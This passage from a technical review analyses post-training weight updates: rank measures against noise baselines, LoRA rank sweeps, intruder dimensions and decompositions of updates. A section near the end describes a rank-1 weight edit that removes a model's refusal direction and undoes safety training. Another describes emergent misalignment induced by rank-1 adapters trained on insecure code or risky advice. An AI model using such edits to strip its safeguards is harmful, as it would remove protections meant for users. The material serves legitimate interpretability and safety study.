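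The two updates had the same norm and were nearly identical by every measure of rank. Their 16 strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of the two real DPO runs (0.28). The shape and main directions of the DPO update therefore hardly depended on whether the model had learned the preferences.

Part of the explanation may be mathematical. At the start of DPO training, swapping the two answers in a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's gradient. The real and control updates are therefore sums of much the same matrices with different signs. A matrix and its negative have the same singular values, and their singular directions span the same spaces, so reversing the sign affects neither the rank measures nor the overlap. This makes the experiment at least as informative about these measures as about preference training.

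The comparison of overlaps also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the second DPO run used real labels on a different sample of pairs, while the control changed the labels on the original pairs. Repeating the original run on the same pairs in a different order would fix this. The model learned the preferences only moderately well, so stronger preference training might have a clearer effect.

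Models trained with real preference labels do behave differently from models trained with random ones. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes models trained on people's answers, with each answer weighted by human preference. For each of four combinations of model and dataset, ten control runs randomly shuffled these preference weights among answers to the same prompt. Training with the real weights increased the model's margin in favour of preferred answers more than any of the forty control runs did.

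### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf, an independent researcher working alone, did all this training on one graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. He measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints to see whether the pattern holds in models trained on a much larger scale. The size of each update is its norm divided by the norm of the original weights.

| Update | Size | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above rounding floor |
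|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 96% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 95% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 78% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 97% |
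| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | – |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 100% |

Every update again combines a high threshold count with a stable rank well below that of noise. The instruct models are not distinguishable from the last three models, which are specialists in code and maths. At 0.5B, the coding model has a more concentrated update than the instruct model built on the same base, but at 1.5B the instruct model's update is more concentrated. The specialists trained on far more data than the instruct models, so only the small matched runs separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the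 amount.

The last column of the table is a check for bf16 rounding error. Altaf simulated this error for each pair and used its largest singular value as a floor, since rounding alone cannot produce a stronger direction. In most updates, nearly all directions are above this floor.

The last two stages of OLMo 2, DPO and reinforcement learning, are exceptions. They changed the weights by less than half a percent, and 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the reinforcement-learning update are exactly zero. Their stable ranks are the lowest in the table, but they reflect a few real directions on top of rounding error. They are therefore not evidence that preference training makes unusually simple changes, and Altaf does not claim they are. SFT accounts for almost all of the change between OLMo 2's base and final models.

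A rank measure also can't show that someone has subtracted the wrong base model, as we saw with the OLMo 2 checkpoints. This may matter for a result from Qi and colleagues, who compared two 14-billion-parameter models trained on matched data, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. They found that the parts of the updates that mix existing directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and concluded that the training method has almost no effect on where the weights move.

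However, the listed starting point for both models is Qwen3-14B, which is itself a post-trained model, rather than Qwen3-14B-Base. If both models started from the base version instead, their measured differences from Qwen3-14B would consist mostly of the gap between Qwen's two releases and would look alike whatever the later training did. The size of the reinforcement-learning update fits this explanation. It came to 8.3% of the weights, close to the 8.4% gap between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, whereas four other maths runs that started from base models changed their weights by only 0.1–0.5%. Comparing both trained models directly with each possible starting point would show which one was used.

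### An unchanged effective rank

These baselines are relevant to the argument in *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that post-training is superficial. The researchers compared seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with their post-trained versions. They measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices, not of the updates, and found almost no change. One attention key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. They infer that post-training largely preserves the spaces spanned by the singular directions, and that the model therefore retains its pretrained knowledge.

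The first step already fails, because the effective rank depends only on singular values and cannot register a change in the directions.

Altaf tested the rest of the argument with random updates. He first reproduced the measurement, finding that post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. He then added Gaussian noise, scaled to the norm of the real update, to each base matrix. In all seven pairs of base and instruct models, neither the real nor the random update changed the effective rank by more than about 0.5%.

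This is because even in Qwen3-0.6B, where the update is 12.7% of the size of the weights, a random update of the same size adds only about 0.127², or 1.6%, to a matrix's energy and spreads that energy over all directions.

The real update produced a working assistant, whereas Gaussian noise cut Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to between 4% and 5% in two draws. This was slightly lower than with the update described earlier that kept the real singular values. Many of the damaged model's answers hit the length limit, but only 7–8% of those that finished were right, compared with 63% for the intact base model.

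Effective rank could therefore stay the same whether post-training was superficial, was deep or had wrecked the model, so an unchanged rank can't show which of these happened. Telling superficial from deep post-training requires a measure that would differ between the two, such as the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated. They also found that post-training raised the best maths score they could reach with SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%. This suggests that post-training did more than make existing performance easier to reach, although the overlap between the post-training data and the test's training set, mentioned earlier, weakens the evidence.

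The real update changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than noise did, depending on the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, an update with the real singular values but random directions changed it by 0.48%, almost as much as Gaussian noise (0.50%) and far more than the real update (0.13%). The shape of the update's spectrum therefore cannot explain the difference, which must come from how the update's directions line up with those of the pretrained weights. This is modest evidence that post-training preserves existing structure, but training on Wikipedia might do the same.

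### When a random update helps

The damage test covered one model and one task, and used the largest of the seven instruct updates. Random weight changes don't always make a model worse. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled many random perturbations of large pretrained models, kept those that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. The results were competitive with standard reinforcement learning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 perturbations per model and found some that improved scores on held-out GSM8K problems in 12 of 18 models. It found none, in any model, that improved the three behaviours that tolerated the narrowest range of weight changes.

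Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, offer a less surprising explanation. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting rather than to expert models hidden near the pretrained weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores without changing its weights, and this worked as well as perturbing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks.

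The argument from effective rank still fails, because a random update small enough to be harmless would change the effective rank even less than the destructive one did. But a random update as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B's, which was 1.2% of the weights, might not be as destructive.

### Other rank comparisons without a baseline

Qi and colleagues argued much as Wu and colleagues did, but used stable rank. They found that updates with stable ranks of up to 382 barely changed the stable rank of the full matrices, and concluded that the existing structure "absorbs" the updates.

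A rough calculation gives the missing noise baseline. A random update adds its own energy to the matrix but leaves the largest singular value almost unchanged, so it raises the stable rank by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the update's relative size. The SFT update of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B has a relative size of 0.189, so noise of that size would raise the stable rank by about 3.6%. The measured rise was 3.2%, about what noise would produce. In three other models with large SFT updates, noise would have raised the stable rank by 4–8%, but it fell by 0.6–2.4%, so those updates do differ from noise.

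*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with random updates of the same norm in image models pretrained on satellite data or ordinary photographs. The random updates left the 32 strongest directions of each weight matrix far more intact than fine-tuning did. Unlike the effective rank, the preservation of these directions therefore distinguishes training from noise of the same size. However, fine-tuning changed many of the satellite models by 30% or more of their weights' norm, so the result may not hold for the much smaller updates typical of language-model post-training.

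### Retesting the Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also proposed Timber, a method that moves a post-trained model partway back towards its base, because they worried that post-training makes answers less varied. Timber decomposes the update and rounds its effective rank up to an integer K. It then keeps the K strongest directions and multiplies the others by a factor λ between 0 and 1. They report that all seven models improved, by an average of 0.4 to 1.7 points over five benchmarks. They also report higher pass@k for Qwen3-0.6B in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

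There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. In the two models that improved most, a single benchmark accounts for about 80% of the average gain. Also, Wu and colleagues write that they chose λ from three values using a separate maths competition, yet in every model the chosen value also has the highest or joint highest average on the five reported benchmarks. If those scores influenced the choice, the gains are partly due to picking the λ that scored best on them.

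Timber changes an update only slightly. Its cutoff is the update's effective rank, which is very high because it is close to that of noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy. Altaf compared Timber on GSM8K with two larger edits. The first used the stable rank, which is much lower, as its cutoff. The second multiplied each matrix's whole update by a single factor, 0.75 on average, chosen to make the result the same size as the first edit's.

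| Edit of Qwen3-0.6B | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff, λ = 0.5 | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update scaled | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Timber had no detectable effect. Scaling down the whole update raised pass@1 by 3.4 points (95% interval 2.4 to 4.5), so on this test the benefit came from making the update smaller, not from choosing directions by rank. The best scaling factor probably depends on the model. When Wu and colleagues scaled the whole update of Llama-3.2-1B, they saw a slight gain at 0.95 and a sharp decline below that.

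Wu and colleagues report their largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. In Altaf's retest, Timber changed accuracy by less than a point at all three values of λ. The intervals, about three points either way, rule out a five-point gain but not a gain of one to three points.

GPQA-Diamond is a poor test for a model this small. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, about what the unedited model scored in both studies. Pass@k is even harder to interpret, because a model whose guesses vary more is more likely to pick the right letter at least once. When Altaf scaled the whole update, average accuracy fell by about 3 points while pass@4 rose by 7.5.

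In his retest, Altaf used his own prompts and scoring, and allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, while Wu and colleagues had allowed 8,192. Doubling his limit made no clear difference. He tested only one of the seven models and did not try thinking mode, so the reported gains in pass@k in that mode remain unchecked.

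## Training with a limited rank

Measuring a finished update shows only how many directions it uses. To find out how many fine-tuning needs, researchers limit the update's rank before training begins. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021 to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning requires.

### How LoRA works

LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

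W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

For an m×n weight matrix, B is m×r and A is r×n, so the update's rank cannot exceed r. The developer chooses r and the scaling constant α. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before.

The adapter has r(m + n) trainable numbers, while the full matrix has mn. A 4096×4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and its adapters are much smaller:

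| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |

Different pairs of B and A can give the same update BA. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged, as does inserting any invertible r×r matrix and its inverse between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the strongest directions of A can therefore differ between two training runs that learned the same update. The original LoRA paper compared these directions across two runs to judge the necessary rank. Comparing the directions of BA instead avoids this problem.

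### What a rank sweep tests

In a rank sweep, researchers train the same model on the same data at several ranks and look for the lowest one that matches full fine-tuning. People have used the results to support three different claims:

- A low-rank update is enough to learn the task.
- Fine-tuning without a rank limit produces a low-rank update.
- The model learned nothing new.

A rank sweep tests only whether a low-rank update is enough to learn the task. Full fine-tuning might learn the task in one direction and make harmless changes in thousands of others. Its update would then have full rank, even though a rank-1 adapter would be enough. A low-rank update can also make new connections, not just strengthen existing directions. In the two-by-two example at the start, both kinds of update had rank 1.

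A failed sweep is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the adapter may have had too few directions, or enough directions but trained badly at the chosen learning rate.

### From 200 numbers to high-rank updates

The idea that fine-tuning needs very few trainable parameters is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer picked a random low-dimensional subspace of all a model's weights and trained only the position within it. They defined a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. In 2021 they reported that 200 parameters were enough for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to reach that 90% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

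This inspired Hu and colleagues to develop LoRA, but intrinsic dimension is not matrix rank. Each of the 200 numbers multiplies a fixed random change to the weights, and a random 4096×4096 matrix has full rank, so the resulting update will generally have full rank in every matrix. The result shows that the task needs little added information, which is closer to what Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured with program lengths than to a finding about spectra. MRPC also has a high baseline, since about two thirds of its sentence pairs are paraphrases and a model that always answers "yes" gets all of those right.

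In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues tested harder tasks, training Llama-2-7B on code and maths. At the usual ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities. The rank of the full fine-tuning updates, measured as the number of directions that hold 90% of the energy, was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. For a LoRA rank of 16, that would mean 160 to 1,600 directions. A 4096×4096 matrix of pure noise needs about 2,090 to hold 90% of its energy.

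This is good evidence against the claim that unrestricted updates are low-rank. It doesn't show whether a low-rank update would have been enough, because the 90% count includes many weak directions that the task may not need.

### When an adapter runs out of room

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines tested this more directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling after that, but more slowly.

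The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both can make LoRA look worse than it is. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. This penalty was the same at every rank, so it probably comes from training a product of two matrices rather than from the rank limit.

The result also depended on which matrices had adapters. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, although both sets had about a quarter of a billion parameters. The rank a task requires therefore depends on which matrices are adapted.

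### Intruder dimensions

Two models can perform equally well with very different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions that the two methods produce. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Decompose the weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
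3. Compute the cosine similarity of each one with every pretrained singular vector.
4. If the highest similarity is below a threshold ε, count the vector as an intruder dimension.

In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can resemble none of the directions in a complete set. If it spreads evenly over all of them, its cosine with each is only 1/64, or about 0.016. For a random vector, the highest of the 4,096 cosines is typically about 0.06.

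The thresholds were much higher than that, so a direction can count as an intruder without being entirely new. In the earlier example where a tiny update turned two directions by 45 degrees, the cosines were 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, both directions would count as intruders, although training had only mixed two existing ones.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined RoBERTa on six classification tasks, and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and LLaMA2 models that other groups had fine-tuned on instructions, code or maths and released. LoRA models had intruders among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. The contrast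 was weaker for code. When the researchers looked beyond the ten strongest directions, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders throughout the spectrum.

The earlier 4096×4096 example shows why low ranks make intruders more likely. An update with 5% of the matrix's norm F, concentrated in one direction, was stronger than any pretrained direction (0.05F against at most 0.040F), so a rank-1 update can create a new strongest direction. The same energy spread evenly over 16 directions gives singular values of 0.0125F, and over 256 directions about 0.003F, both too small to stand out from the pretrained directions.

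The rank limit is only one cause of intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank, high-rank adapters for RoBERTa had few or no intruders, but when they fixed α at 8, intruders appeared at every rank. With α fixed, even a rank-768 adapter, which has no rank limit on RoBERTa's square matrices, produced updates with an effective rank below 50, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders, which suggests that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates their strongest directions. Because LoRA can produce a concentrated update even without a rank limit, the low rank of a LoRA update is weak evidence of what the task required.

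### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa as the rise in loss on text like its pretraining data. LoRA models generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even at the same accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, though, LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot more.

In a set of rank-8 runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task. A higher learning rate or longer training could increase both intruders and forgetting, so the researchers also multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ and left the rest unchanged. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes.

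| Model and task | Rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Mildly shrinking the intruder dimension removed a good deal of the forgetting with little loss in performance on the fine-tuning task. Stronger shrinking hurt that performance substantially at low ranks, presumably because the intruder dimension carries more of what the model learned at those ranks.

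In the control experiment, shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead of an intruder increased forgetting. This is not a fair test of whether intruders are especially harmful, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, whereas shrinking a pretrained direction damages the model further. A fairer control would undo an equal amount of the update elsewhere. The experiment shows that intruders account for much of the forgetting, but they may be no more harmful than any other part of the update with the same energy.

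The problem grows when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks.

### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

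Reinforcement learning appears to need far less capacity than SFT. When Thinking Machines used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B-Base and the larger DeepMath dataset, the learning curves were almost identical for full fine-tuning and the different LoRA ranks. Models trained with either method began to write longer answers in which they checked their work and backtracked.

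Schulman's explanation counts information. In SFT, every token of an example answer tells the model something, roughly one bit per token. In the policy-gradient methods used for RLVR, the only new information is the reward. The gradient from one answer is

G = S × Adv,

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than the average. Once the model has written the answer, S is the same whatever the reward function is. All the information about the reward is therefore in Adv. If Adv can take B different values, it carries at most log₂B bits, or about one bit for a simple right-or-wrong reward.

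The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives 320,000 bits of reward information at one bit per answer. Rank-1 adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters. Earlier work estimated that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapters could store nearly 20 times the information in the rewards. By the same estimate, they could store only about 6 million tokens of SFT data at one bit per token, and large instruction datasets contain far more.

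The count explains why rank 1 can be enough, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good rank-1 solution. It also doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. A chess program given only the rules and the results of its own games receives very little information per game, yet such programs have become stronger than any human player. Rank 1 also describes the change to each matrix separately, and Llama-3.1-8B has 224 of these matrices across 32 layers, whose small changes combine nonlinearly.

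### Adapter comparisons that disagree

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about rank 1 in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with more than 12 kinds of adapter and tested it on six maths benchmarks. The averages they report differ from the means of the benchmark scores they list, so the table gives both.

| Training | Reported average | Mean of the six listed scores |
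|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full | 44.9 | 38.8 |

Rank 1 brought no improvement by either average. Yin and colleagues conclude that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. But full training gained only 2 to 4 points, and rank 16 beat rank 32, so the experiment had little power to distinguish between ranks. They also used the same learning rate for every method and otherwise tried only lower ones. Since Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, the rank-1 adapter may have trained too slowly.

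The starting point of the adapter can matter as much as its rank. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts from the strongest pretrained directions, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. In Yin and colleagues' tests, PiSSA collapsed to an average score of 0.2 and MiLoRA to 18.0. They attribute PiSSA's failure to a conflict with RLVR's tendency to avoid the strongest directions. They argue that MiLoRA's adapter starts so close to zero that the gradient soon pulls it towards those same directions. But standard LoRA starts at exactly zero and trained without trouble, so a near-zero start cannot fully explain MiLoRA's collapse.

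*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) reports no such collapse in its main experiments. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PiSSA averaged 32.3 over four maths benchmarks, slightly more than standard LoRA's 31.4. PiSSA did collapse on a smaller model at a higher learning rate. It starts with sizeable values in both A and B, so a given learning rate changes the weights more than it does in standard LoRA, where B starts at zero. The training settings are therefore a likely cause of the failure, and the choice of directions may have mattered little.

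GeoRA, Zhang, Shi and colleagues' own method, selects the smallest weights of the pretrained matrix and those that contribute least to its strongest directions, then starts the adapter from the main directions of those weights. At rank 16 it averaged 34.0 on the same benchmarks, about the same as full fine-tuning (33.8) and well above the base model (26.5). This is good evidence that a low-rank update can be enough for RLVR. They also claim that GeoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but on three of the five tests outside maths, they list identical scores for full fine-tuning and the base model. This looks like a copying error, and it occurs with both of the models they tested.

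They also examined the update from full fine-tuning and found that a few directions were far stronger than the rest. This is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because strict rank counts weak directions too.

A low-rank update can also be large. Zhang, Shi and colleagues report that standard LoRA changed the singular values of Qwen3-8B by 23.5% of their overall size. If this figure describes the merged weights, the inequality given earlier implies that the update's norm was at least 23.5% of the weights' norm. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on maths without a rank limit changed the weights by only 0.1–0.5%.

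Raising the rank can also worsen results. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested ranks from 1 to 256 on Qwen3-8B and found steady results at low ranks, then an abrupt collapse between 64 and 128. The collapsed adapters used only a small fraction of their available rank, much like the high-rank adapters that Shuttleworth and colleagues trained with a fixed α. The sweep used one random seed, and the collapse contrasts with the nearly identical curves that Thinking Machines obtained after tuning the learning rate. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) reports that the best way to initialise LoRA for RLVR is also still unsettled.

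### Preferences and refusals

Most of these sweeps used maths tasks. For preference training, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a comparison on LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly beat RLHF on all the weights, with much less memory. LoRA can therefore be enough for preference training, but this comparison does not establish the lowest rank that would work.

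Refusal is a more extreme case. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Let u be a unit vector in that direction. Replacing a weight matrix W with W − uuᵀW stops the matrix from writing anything along u. The change, −uuᵀW, has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. When they made this edit in every matrix that writes to the model's common vector space, the models mostly stopped refusing, so a rank-1 change to each of these matrices can undo one of the main results of safety training.

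### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Emergent misalignment is an even clearer test of whether low rank means a small change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, may start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

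Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions rose sharply. Such an adapter on one of this model's feed-forward matrices has about 19,000 trainable parameters, compared with 14 billion parameters in the whole model.

A rank-1 update has the form baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For any input x, it adds (a·x)b to the matrix's output, so the input changes only how much of b is added. If nearly all inputs have a similar component along a, the update pushes the model in the same direction in nearly every conversation. If later layers already treat b as a sign of hostility or recklessness, that one direction is enough to change the tone of almost everything the model writes.

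Rao and colleagues also found that answer length accounted for most of an apparent cure for misalignment. After training on about 40 examples of safe advice, the model seemed cured, and further training on risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the effect disappeared and they could misalign the model again. A sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first phase of training.

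In some cases, a lower rank makes misalignment worse. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at different ranks and collected 800 answers to unrelated questions at each rank.

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

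Full SFT on the same data gave a misalignment rate of about 0.3%. The high-rank models answered more often in code, which could hide misalignment, but the trend also held among coherent prose answers. The rank-1 model was also the least coherent, so training may have disrupted it more in general. However, its average internal activations moved only a little over half as far as those of the fully fine-tuned model, even though it was far more misaligned.

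Drake and Eberstadt think that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has and that happens to write insecure code. The weights provide some support for this. The LoRA update for insecure code pointed towards the persona direction about 3.7 times as strongly as a random update would, compared with 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code and 1.4 times for full SFT on insecure code. The direction also existed before post-training. In the base model's activations, it ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time.

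A rank limit may itself push training towards directions that the model already has. If so, finding such reuse in a LoRA model is weak evidence that unrestricted post-training only reweights existing structure.

The effect of rank is inconsistent, however. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low rank in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment instead rose with rank. Averaged across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, it was 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128, with one run per combination. These adapters were only on the query and value matrices, so at rank 4 they may have learned too little of the harmful data to misbehave.

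The training data probably explains part of the difference. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and it made about 22% of answers misaligned even when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32B model. Nghiem and colleagues found rates of 17% to 37% after full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Extra capacity may help a model learn the harm itself from openly harmful text, but it may also let a model trained on insecure code learn the narrow skill without the persona.

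## Removing or rescaling parts of an update

The size of each part of an update does not show what that part does. A part with 0.1% of the energy might determine whether the model finishes its answers, while a part with half the energy might have no effect. To find out, researchers can delete one part, or keep it and delete the rest of the update, and then test the model again. A part is unnecessary for the test if the score holds without it, and sufficient if it preserves the score on its own.

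An experiment that removes or rescales part of an update needs a control edit of the same size, because a large deletion may disrupt the network even if the model learned nothing in the deleted part. Very small deletions rarely do harm, whatever they contain.

### Three parts of an update

Qi and colleagues ran the broadest set of these edits. They start from P = U₀ᵀΔWV₀, the update written in the pretrained frame, and split ΔW into three parts:

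- diagonal: U₀ diag(P) V₀ᵀ
- off-diagonal: U₀ (P − diag(P)) V₀ᵀ
- out-of-frame: ΔW − U₀PV₀ᵀ

The energies of the parts add up because the parts are perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero. The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The columns of U₀ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V₀, so the inner product of U₀AV₀ᵀ and U₀BV₀ᵀ equals that of A and B. A diagonal matrix and an off-diagonal one have no nonzero position in common, so their inner product is zero. For the out-of-frame part R, U₀ᵀRV₀ = P − P = 0, so its inner product with any matrix inside the frame is also zero.

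The k-th diagonal entry of P is also the first-order change in the k-th singular value. Deleting the diagonal from a small update therefore roughly restores the old singular values, but this fails for a large update. For example, if training rotates both the left and right singular vectors of a matrix with singular values 10 and 5 by 30 degrees, the singular values stay the same, but P has −1.25 and 1.25 on its diagonal and about 2.17 off it. Deleting the diagonal then changes the singular values to about 10.8 and 4.2.

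The possible effects of the out-of-frame part depend on the shape of the matrix. A key matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so three quarters of the input directions have no effect on its output. An out-of-frame update lets those directions affect the output. The outputs of the gate and up matrices already depend on every input direction, and there the out-of-frame part adds new output patterns. Qi and colleagues stress that this applies only to the individual matrix, since other layers may already use the same directions.

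### Energy shares close to chance

They applied this split to twelve training chains from eight model families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The chains contain 29 training steps, including SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. All the steps passed the cosine test described earlier, with values above 0.9999, but they differed on a stricter measure, the largest shift in any singular value as a percentage of the top one. This averaged less than 0.04% in every step after SFT, compared with 8.6% in the SFT stage of Klear-Reasoner, which started from Qwen3-8B-Base and changed the weights by 29%.

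The diagonal held at most 1.1% of the energy in all but three steps. The exceptions were DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (20.4%), Klear-Reasoner's SFT (14.9%) and a web-research agent (3.3%). A random update puts a share of its energy on the diagonal equal to one divided by the matrix's longer side, so the two largest exceptions were hundreds of times above chance. Many of the other shares are too small to compare, since the paper rounds them to the nearest 0.1%.

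Qi and colleagues note that matrix shape largely determines how the rest divides between the off-diagonal and out-of-frame parts. The shapes of the seven matrices in each layer also give the out-of-frame share of a random update, and the measured shares are close to it:

| Base model | Random update | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
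| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.2% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 39.7% | 46.9% |

If anything, these updates leaned slightly towards the pretrained frame.

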